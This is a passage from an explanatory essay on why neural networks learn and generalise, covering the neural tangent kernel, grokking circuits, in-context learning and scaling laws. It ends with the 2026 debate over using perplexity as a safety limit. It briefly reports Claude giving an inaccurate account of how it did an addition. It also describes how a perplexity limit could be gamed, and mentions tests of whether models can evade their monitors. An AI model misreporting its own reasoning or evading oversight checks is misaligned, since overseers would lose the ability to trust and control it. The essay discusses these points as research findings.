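where θ₀ is the random starting point. Each slope in ∇f(x, θ₀) is a feature of the input that never changes, and training only chooses the coefficients θ − θ₀.

Widening a network helps it satisfy this, because each weight then has to move less and the network stays closer to its tangent. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of 10,000 middle units, each about 1 or −1, and divides the total by 100, the square root of 10,000. Moving each outgoing weight by 0.01 in the right direction changes the output by 10,000 × 0.01 / 100 = 1. If the units' own outputs also shift by 0.01, the products of the two shifts add at most another 0.01. With a million units, shifts of 0.001 are enough to change the output by 1, and the extra term is at most 0.001.

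Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the approximation becomes exact in the limit of infinite width. They describe training through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are:

$$
K(x,x')=\nabla f(x,\theta)\cdot\nabla f(x',\theta)
$$

If gradient descent corrects the output at x′, the kernel determines how much the output at x changes. In the two-weight model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from the previous section, the slopes are the inputs, so the kernel of (1, 1) with itself is 2 and its kernel with (1, 0) is 1. Training on (1, 1) raised the prediction there from 0 to 2, so it raised the prediction for (1, 0) by half as much, to 1.

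At infinite width the kernel stays constant throughout training. It depends on the network's depth, its non-linear step and the spread of its starting weights, but not on the training data. With squared loss, the network's error is then a sum of patterns, each shrinking in proportion to e^(−λt) with its own λ. By time t = 5, a pattern with λ = 1 has less than 1% of its error left, while one with λ = 0.01 still has 95%. Jacot and colleagues suggest this as a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the slow patterns, which may contain much of the noise.

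Training such networks is literally curve fitting, because it is a regression on fixed features, much like fitting a cubic but with far more features.

### Evidence that real networks learn features

The result depends on the scale of the network's output as well as on its width. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes two ways the same finite network can learn. If we multiply its output by a large constant, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, and training stays close to the tangent. Researchers call this the lazy regime. If we make the output small, the network enters the rich regime, where the weights have to move further and the features change.

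Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that for a broad family of scalings, an infinitely wide network either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. They computed both limits for Word2Vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers so that similar words have similar lists. In the kernel limit, the lists for American cities and states were essentially random even after training. In the feature-learning limit, cities and states formed separate groups. An infinitely wide network can therefore learn features with the right scaling.

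The difference between the rich and lazy regimes also affects generalisation. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports an experiment on XOR, a rule that gives "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds. Training left out one region of the inputs, and only the networks in the rich regime gave the right answers there.

*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) compares how quickly test error falls with more training data for a convolutional network and for two related kernels. One kernel corresponds to an infinitely wide version of the network, and the other is computed from the finite network's starting weights. The training data were realistic computer-generated pictures of dogs and horses. In each case, the test error after training on n examples was roughly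 proportional to n^(−β), so a larger β means that error falls faster as data are added.

| Method | β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | About 10 times as much |
| Kernel at infinite width | 0.213 | About 26 times as much |
| Kernel from the starting weights | 0.185 | About 42 times as much |

When Vyas and colleagues kept the training set at 4,000 pictures and widened the network, its accuracy first improved and then got worse, moving toward that of the infinite-width kernel. They don't claim that this happens for every task and network, but their result shows that a network can be far from the kernel regime at the sizes people use.

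*Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) disputes the usual explanation for such gaps. An infinitely wide network already contains an endless variety of features, so it may not need to learn new ones. The paper argues that kernels do worse because they describe plain SGD, while the best networks use Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. A version of the kernel built for Adam-like training closed the gap. The difference in optimiser may explain some published comparisons, but not the one by Vyas and colleagues, who trained the network and both kernels with the same form of SGD.

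### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

Domingos claimed in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) that something like the kernel description also holds for ordinary networks. On his account, deep networks are approximately equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data" and predicts by comparing new inputs with the stored ones. If he is right, people are wrong to attribute deep learning's success to the discovery of new representations.

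The proof is short. When gradient descent takes very small steps, the chain rule gives the rate at which the output at any input x changes during training:

$$
\frac{d f(x)}{dt}=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}K_t(x,x_n)\,\ell'_n(t)
$$

Here K_t is the kernel at time t, and ℓ′ₙ(t) is the slope of the loss on training example n with respect to the network's output. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

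$$
f(x,\theta_T)=f(x,\theta_0)-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int_0^T K_t(x,x_n)\,\ell'_n(t)\,dt
$$

Every prediction is therefore the untrained network's output plus one contribution from each training example. The proof does not require the network to be wide.

Critics accept the formula but dispute what Domingos concludes from it. An ordinary kernel machine computes b + Σ aₙK(x, xₙ), with one fixed kernel and coefficients that don't depend on x. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, point out that writing the formula this way makes the coefficients depend on x. Strictly, only the rate of change at each moment is a kernel machine. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, add that training with the step sizes people use doesn't follow the smooth path that Domingos assumes. They derive an exact version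 for classifiers, with coefficients that don't depend on x. But they do so partly by treating the final conversion into log-probabilities as part of the network, which moves the influence of the network's errors into the kernel.

What matters most is that the kernel itself changes during training. In the previous section's model with squared weights, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², the kernel is

$$
K_t(x,x')=4w_1x_1x_1'+4w_2x_2x_2'
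$$

The two weights start out equal, so both inputs count equally toward similarity. By the end of training, w₁ is about a thousand times as large as w₂, and the first input counts that much more. We can still describe this model as comparing new inputs with stored ones, but training has determined what counts as similar, which people usually call learning a feature.

*Properties of the After Kernel* (2021) tests how much these changes help by freezing the kernel at the end of training and using it in a support vector machine. The frozen kernel worked much better than the kernel from the start of training on handwritten digits and on pictures of cats and dogs. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) extend Domingos's formula to SGD and Adam, where the kernel also changes during training and depends on the data. They still partly agree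 with Domingos, describing training as selecting features from a space that the architecture fixes in advance. That is true, but the space contains everything the network can compute, including an algorithm for addition.

### A network that learned to add

Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Grokking* (2022) that a network can switch from memorising answers to computing them long after it has fitted its training data. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to complete tables of operations such as division modulo 97. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. Trained on half the division table, a network got nearly every training example right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved little until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after about a million. They called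 this delayed improvement "grokking".

Smaller training sets made the delay longer. For one table, when 25% to 30% of the entries were used for training, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, the network needed less than half as much data to generalise as it did with most other changes tested. The network failed to generalise on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the training entries, even with 95% of the table.

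Power and colleagues noticed circles in plots of the trained weights for modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm behind them using a different network, a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data. Some accounts, including Furman's in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, attribute this experiment to Power's group.

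The network turns addition into rotation. To see how, take a clock with five hours numbered 0 to 4 and add 3 and 4. Each hour is 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. With w standing for 72 degrees, the network represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, then combines them with a standard identity:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\cos(w(a+b))&=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)\\
&=(-0.809)(0.309)-(-0.588)(-0.951)\approx-0.809
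\end{aligned}
$$

A similar identity gives the sine, 0.588. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of

$$
\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)
$$

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1.000 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

The score is highest at 2, which is the right answer because 7 leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. The network doesn't need to divide, because a full turn around the circle ends at the point where it started.

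One circle doesn't separate 113 possible answers well. Nanda's network uses five circles, on which each step from one number to the next is a turn of 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times 360/113 degrees. On the first circle alone, the right answer scores 1 and the answer eight places away scores 0.998. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the other scores 1.40.

A plausible explanation of a network's weights can be wrong, so Nanda and colleagues tested theirs by changing the network. If it was right, the middle layer should use only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five circles. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while removing only them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability (ln 113 ≈ 4.73). A sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores.

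They also measured how the algorithm developed during training, and found that the jump in accuracy came at the end of a gradual process. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised the training examples. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it gradually came to rely on the circles for those examples, while the test loss barely changed. The test loss fell suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the new method.

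### Why the network stopped memorising

Once the network has memorised the training sums, further changes to it can barely reduce the loss. Vikrant Varma and colleagues explain its later switch to computing the answers as a competition between two circuits, meaning parts of the network that carry out particular computations. A circuit that memorises needs larger weights for every extra example, while one that computes the answer does not. With enough data, weight decay therefore favours the circuit that computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two predictions from this explanation as confirmed. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on a much smaller set.

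Weight decay probably isn't the only possible cause. Nanda's networks never grokked this task without some form of regularisation, meaning a method that discourages overfitting. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their most dramatic example, which took a million steps. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) discusses another account, by Tanishq Kumar and colleagues, in which the network first fits the data with its features almost fixed (the lazy regime) and later learns better features (the rich regime).

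*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a move from "rote memorization to principled understanding". If this is understanding, it is very narrow. The network has symbols for the numbers 0 to 112 and circles that fit a 113-hour clock, so it can't add on a clock with 114 hours.

### From clocks to language models

One could reasonably object that modular addition was bound to have a tidy solution. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a small network trained for one task, and that larger models contain many more circuits. Nearly four years later, in November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely shown how to track a circuit as it forms. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports delayed generalisation on handwritten digits, film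 reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed an unusual training set-up.

Researchers have found recognisable parts in realistic networks too. Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories. As Furman recounts, one unit in the network responds to dog heads and gets its strongest inputs from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A car detector combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. The network uses the same edge detectors for many kinds of object. Nobody specified these intermediate categories, and the training labels named only whole objects.

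Circles also appear in language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied three models with six to eight billion parameters. The models represented numbers partly as positions on several circles, including one that repeats every ten numbers and therefore tracks the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by combining these positions, much as the small network does, though the match is less exact.

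In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's researchers examined the inside of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before it answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

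These results answer part of the objection, since large models contain intermediate steps that researchers can find and change. But the model's addition method is more like a collection of useful shortcuts than a textbook algorithm. The researchers also studied a simplified replacement for the model, and estimated that their technique gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. On the other prompts, the model may use tidy procedures that the technique misses, or it may not use tidy procedures at all.

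### A fitted function that fits functions

A language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its input, even though its parameters don't change while it answers. This ability, called in-context learning, is the clearest case of a fitted function that carries out its own learning procedure.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Shivam Garg and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of (x, y) pairs instead of text. The pairs in each sequence came from a new, randomly chosen linear function, and the network had to predict each y from the pairs before it. After training, it predicted the values of new linear functions about as accurately as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line. Similar training worked when the functions were decision trees or small neural networks.

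For example, suppose the input contains (1, 0) → 3 and (0, 1) → −1, and the network has to predict the output at (2, 1). The only linear function with no constant term that fits both examples is 3x₁ − x₂, so the answer is 5. If the first two outputs were −3 and 1, the answer would be −5. The network has to give both answers with the same parameters, so it must do something equivalent to fitting the linear function each time it runs.

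One way to do this uses attention, the part of a transformer that lets each position gather information from earlier ones. Attention adds up values from those positions, giving more weight to the ones that match the current position best. In a simplified version, the weight is just the dot product of two lists of numbers. If the example inputs xᵢ are what the layer matches against and the outputs yᵢ are the values, then for a new input x it computes

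$$
\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)
$$

Now take a linear model whose weights are zero, and let it make one gradient descent step of size η on half the sum of squared errors. The weights become ηΣyᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for x is

$$
\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)
$$

The two calculations are the same apart from the constant η. With η = 1, the example above gives 3 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 5. One step is enough here because the two example inputs are at right angles and have length one. Other examples need more steps, which further layers could supply. The formula is also a kernel machine with the dot product as its kernel, and this one actually stores its examples and compares new inputs with them.

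Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed this mechanism in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) and found that simplified transformers trained on regression closely matched it. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues found the same year that trained transformers resembled different algorithms, including gradient descent and exact least squares, depending on their depth and the noise in the data.

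The training data also have to be varied enough. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on limited collections of linear functions. When the collection was small, the network behaved as if the answer had to come from one of the functions it had seen, and did badly on new ones. When the collection was large enough, the network fitted new functions nearly as well as a standard regression method. As in grokking, the network could rely on stored answers or a general method, and here which one it used depended on the variety of the data.

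### Does this happen in large language models?

The evidence that large language models run gradient descent internally is much weaker. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues (2023) objected that the regression experiments train a network specifically to learn from examples, while language models acquire this ability by training on ordinary text. They also found that in the language model LLaMA-7B, changing the order of the examples affected in-context learning and real gradient descent differently.

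Other researchers have looked for simpler mechanisms. An induction head is a unit of attention that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. A function-vector head produces a list of numbers that represents the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". Adding that list to the model's internal numbers can make the model perform the task without any examples. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared the two in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) by disabling them in twelve language models. In-context learning depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

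When a task is familiar, the examples may mainly select which of its existing skills a model uses. This fits the finding of Gröger and colleagues that adding the same list of numbers for every input is often enough to adapt a model to a task.

In *Learning without training* (2025), Benoit Dherin and colleagues prove that the effect of the context on part of a transformer is the same as that of a small change to its weights. Suppose the context changes the input of a layer with weight matrix W from a to a + δ. Then

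$$
W(a+\delta)=\Big(W+\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{|a|^2}\Big)a
$$

so we can leave the input alone and change the weights instead. But this equation holds for any δ, including one that makes the answer worse. It gives us a way to describe in-context learning as a change of weights, without showing that the change improves the fit to the examples.

### Do separate networks learn the same features?

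Barak's experiment with joined networks suggested that separately trained networks have features in common, which would be unlikely if those features were accidents of the random starting weights. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that performed well on more tasks also represented pictures more like one another. They also compared image networks with language models by checking whether pictures that an image network represents similarly have captions that a language model represents similarly. The match was closer for better language models, even though they were trained on text.

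Huh and colleagues suggest that networks are converging on a shared model of the world, because the pictures and text they learn from both come from the same world. Agreement between networks is rising but still low. On a scale where 1 means two networks find exactly the same neighbours, the scores between language and image networks reached only about 0.16. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

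For text alone the evidence is stronger. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) learned to translate one model's representations of texts into another's without using any text that both models had represented. The two sets of representations must therefore have something in common. This doesn't show that every network would learn the same common features, since the models learned from similar kinds of text.

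Similar representations don't guarantee similar procedures either. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues on modular addition, in which every network arranged the numbers in circles. Some networks then used the rotation method above, which Zhong and colleagues call the "Clock", while others used a less familiar one, the "Pizza". *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to other operations and finds that networks draw on the same family of circuits, but which circuits a given network learns, and in what order, is arbitrary.

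### What the function-fitting view can absorb

The function-fitting view can accommodate some of these findings, although a commenter on Davis's essay argues that they are missing from any theory that considers only inputs and outputs. A dog-head detector is a learned input to the regression in the final layer. Least squares is itself a function that takes some examples and a new input and returns a prediction, and Garg's transformers learned it by minimising squared error. It is also unsurprising that different networks converge on similar features if those features help with prediction whichever network uses them.

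Describing a network by the function it computes leaves out differences that matter. A complete lookup table, a Clock network and a Pizza network can all give the same answers to all 12,769 sums modulo 113, but they will respond differently if someone deletes a circle or continues training on other data. Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing applies to the network itself. A record of Claude's answers could show that it says "Austin" when someone asks about Dallas, but the researchers had to know which steps produced that answer to predict that Claude would say "Sacramento" after a change to its Texas features.

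## Does the training loss show what a system can do?

One striking success of the function-fitting view is that developers can estimate a language model's loss before paying to train it, because loss on new text falls along a smooth curve as they add parameters, text and computation. But knowing the loss in advance doesn't mean knowing what the model will be able to do. This became a practical problem in late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using loss to set limits on AI development.

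### Predicting the loss

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to about 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

$$
L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}
$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, like the noise term in curve fitting. The second term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. Both are power laws, so doubling N multiplies the second term by 2^(−α), however large N already is.

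The original constants have been superseded. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the original formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's group had averaged the errors when they should have summed them, so their search program stopped before it reached the best constants. Rounding the constants for publication made the fit even worse.

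| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected (2024) | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Hoffmann's group went on to train a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its predicted loss is

$$
1.8172+\frac{482.01}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.3478}}+\frac{2085.43}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.3658}}\approx 1.817+0.081+0.075\approx 1.97
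$$

The original constants give 1.92. The two predictions are close, but the formulas imply very different ways to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. At Chinchilla's scale, the original formula implies about 70 tokens per parameter and the corrected one about 20. Hoffmann's group used the latter ratio, based on two other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the original analysis in various ways and found that the recommended ratio held up.

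Doubling both the parameters and the text takes about four times the computation and lowers the predicted loss from 1.97 to 1.94. Ten times the computation, split evenly between parameters and text, shrinks the part of the loss above E by about a third.

### A power law from function fitting

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive a power law by treating a network as a more efficient version of the lookup table from the universal approximation theorem. Suppose the inputs fill a box with d dimensions, and we cut it into N small boxes with sides of length s. Then N = s^(−d). In each box the model fits a sloping plane to the true function. If the function is smooth, the gap between the two is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴. Since s = N^(−1/d),

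$$
L\;\propto\;s^4=N^{-4/d}
$$

In two dimensions, using four times as many boxes halves the length of their sides and cuts the loss to a sixteenth. In 50 dimensions, the same improvement takes 2⁵⁰ times as many boxes, or about 10¹⁵. Log loss follows the same law once we subtract the floor E, because near its minimum it also grows with the square of the error.

To avoid the curse of dimensionality, Sharma and Kaplan propose that d counts only the independent ways the data vary that matter for the task. To measure d, they take the list of numbers that a network's last hidden layer produces for each input and compare its distances to the nearest and second-nearest other lists. In a space with many dimensions, these two distances are almost the same.

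The theory did well in a controlled test, where networks learned to imitate randomly generated networks with 2 to 19 relevant inputs. The measured dimension was almost exactly 4/α. Language models fit less well. Their exponent of about 0.076 implies 53 dimensions, while the measured dimension was at least 90. The theory allows this mismatch, because it only limits how slow learning can be for a smooth function, and learning can be faster if the function has simpler structure. But the exponent of 0.076 comes from a formula with no floor, and the theory is about the loss above the floor. The corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 is a better comparison, even though it comes from different models and text, and it implies only about 11.5 dimensions. Smoothness and dimension alone therefore seem to leave out most of what makes text learnable.

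### A power law from separate skills

The missing structure might consist of skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text depends on a long list of separate facts and abilities, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. In the simplest version, each token depends on at most one skill, and the share of tokens that depend on the k-th skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)). A model that has learned the first n skills still does badly on the tokens that need any of the others, so its loss above the floor is

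$$
L_n-L_\infty\;\propto\;\sum_{k>n}k^{-(\alpha+1)}\;\approx\;\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}
$$

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the loss follows a power law in N with exponent α. The loss falls more slowly with the amount of text, because later skills are rarer. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn any skill, n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), so the exponent for data is α/(α+1). For example, with α = 1, halving the excess loss takes twice as many parameters but four times as much text.

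On this account, the smooth loss curve is an average of many sudden jumps. Michaud and colleagues built a data set of 500 tasks, some much more common than others, to show that this can happen. Each task was to compute the parity of three particular bits out of 100. Networks learned each task abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The results on real text are less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about ten million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Most tokens may depend on several skills, or models may learn gradually, with no separate skills to find. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is discrete.

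They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters a small model would adjust to predict them better. Many groups had an obvious theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and the theory predicted −1.08. However, they calculated that prediction from an exponent fitted without a floor. The Chinchilla exponent would predict −1.35, which is also within 0.2 of the measured slope, so this test is not very informative.

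The relation between the two exponents is a stricter test of the theory. If α is 0.348, the exponent for data should be 0.348/1.348, or 0.26. The corrected fit gives 0.366 with a standard error of 0.02, so the simplest version of the theory fails. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares this version with a "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another and each takes about as long as the last. The domino model makes the exponents for parameters and training time equal, which is closer to published results. But if the frequency of skills falls off as 1/k, both models imply that adding parameters doesn't help at all, which is clearly wrong.

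Later evidence supports sudden improvements more strongly than it supports the claim that frequency alone determines their order. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. It also cites evidence that language models learn the parts of a task before the whole. A model may therefore learn a rare skill early if that skill builds on common ones, and may not learn a common skill until it has learned the prerequisites.

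### How little a decisive skill can change the loss

Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a certain skill, and a model that masters it raises the probability of the right token there from 0.5% to 74%. This saves 5 nats on each of those tokens, since ln(0.74/0.005) ≈ 5. The average loss falls by

$$
\frac{5}{100{,}000}=0.00005
$$

Doubling Chinchilla's parameters and text would lower the loss by nearly 700 times as much as the skill does. The skill might be finding the key step in a proof, which is worth far more to a mathematician than slightly better guesses about commas, but its effect on the loss depends only on how many tokens it affects and by how much. A fall of 0.01 could come from 200 skills like this one or from better guesses about commas. The formula for L(N, D) predicts the total loss but not which of these improvements lowered it.

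### Are sudden abilities real?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of what they called emergent abilities, which small language models lacked and larger ones had. Performance on some tasks stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. This pattern is one reason Barak compared deep learning to teaching a student. If abilities appear without warning, developers would be wrong to feel reassured by a smooth loss curve.

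Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer, and the score is 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If the model gets each token right with the same probability, then its chance of getting the whole answer right is that probability to the tenth power:

| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance that the whole answer is right |
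|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but the last column shows almost no improvement and then a sudden jump. Many of the reported jumps become gradual increases when the score gives credit for each correct token.

This explains many cases well, but the jumps still matter. Someone who runs a program needs every line to work, so the last column matters most to them. Harsh scoring also can't explain every jump. In the experiment with 500 parity tasks, the log loss dropped suddenly on each task, even though log loss gives partial credit. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually build up useful internal features while their performance stays poor, and then suddenly master the task. This steady progress can be seen only by looking inside the network.

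A model's loss can also improve while its score on a multiple-choice test gets worse. Suppose a larger model assigns the right answer a probability of 4%, up from 2% in a smaller model, which lowers its loss. If the probability of a tempting wrong answer also rises from 1% to 5%, the larger model will get a question wrong that the smaller one got right. To predict the test score, we would also need the probabilities of the wrong answers, which the loss on the right answer doesn't include.

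Loss is still a useful guide to overall ability. Among models that have only been pretrained, it is a better predictor than size or training computation of how well a model picks up tasks from examples. Developers can also use it to predict average accuracy over many tasks fairly well, but individual abilities are much harder to predict.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in November 2026 that the industry should use this general link. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposes perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity equals the loss. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in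 understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses are lower than Chinchilla's partly because OpenAI measured them on computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary text. The three losses correspond to a (geometric) average probability of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token, so the model behind the first ChatGPT and one that does original mathematics differ by ten percentage points on this measure.

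Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki can extend the loss curve, but people have learned which abilities appear at a given loss only from experience.

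Jared Kaplan, co-author of the 4/d law and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but argued that it would make a poor limit by itself. His main evidence came from OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the numbers below. The scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests.

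| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. As Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so doesn't affect the pretraining loss.

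Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. The table is consistent with this. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lacked the heavy reinforcement learning that o1 and o3 received, and of those two, the one with the lower loss scored higher. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and later training as letting it use that knowledge.

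### How much the loss leaves out

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov (2026) estimated how much of the improvement in capability is not reflected in training loss, using 19 models with public weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Pretraining loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' capability scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on how far loss can fall could at most halve the speed of progress.

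The contribution of pretraining also changes over time. Mowshowitz points out that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Since GPT-5.3 the loss has been falling quickly again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact. One worry was that newer models train on more code, which is the kind of text OpenAI used to measure the loss. But Ivanov found similar results when measuring loss on web pages instead, which counts against that worry.

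Comparing losses across companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently. If a model's total loss on a word is 2 nats, its loss per token is 2 nats when the word is one token and 1 nat when it is two. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so its models would look closer to any limit than they are. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this.

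Deliberate manipulation would be harder to deal with. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur. A milder version would be enough to get round a limit on perplexity. If one token in 10,000 contains a capital Z and the model gives each of these a probability of e^(−1000), its average loss rises by 0.1, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An auditor would notice this trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones.

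They still support a limit on perplexity as one part of a wider agreement. Kaplan worries more about the incentives it would create, because companies could respond by pretraining smaller models and relying more on reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. He would rather measure the finished systems, with a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade the programs that monitor it, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

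## Do the data and the loss settle behaviour on new kinds of input?

The training loss and the test error depend only on inputs that the source of the training examples can produce. But people also use AI systems on inputs unlike anything in training, and even a perfect fit may not determine what the systems do with those.

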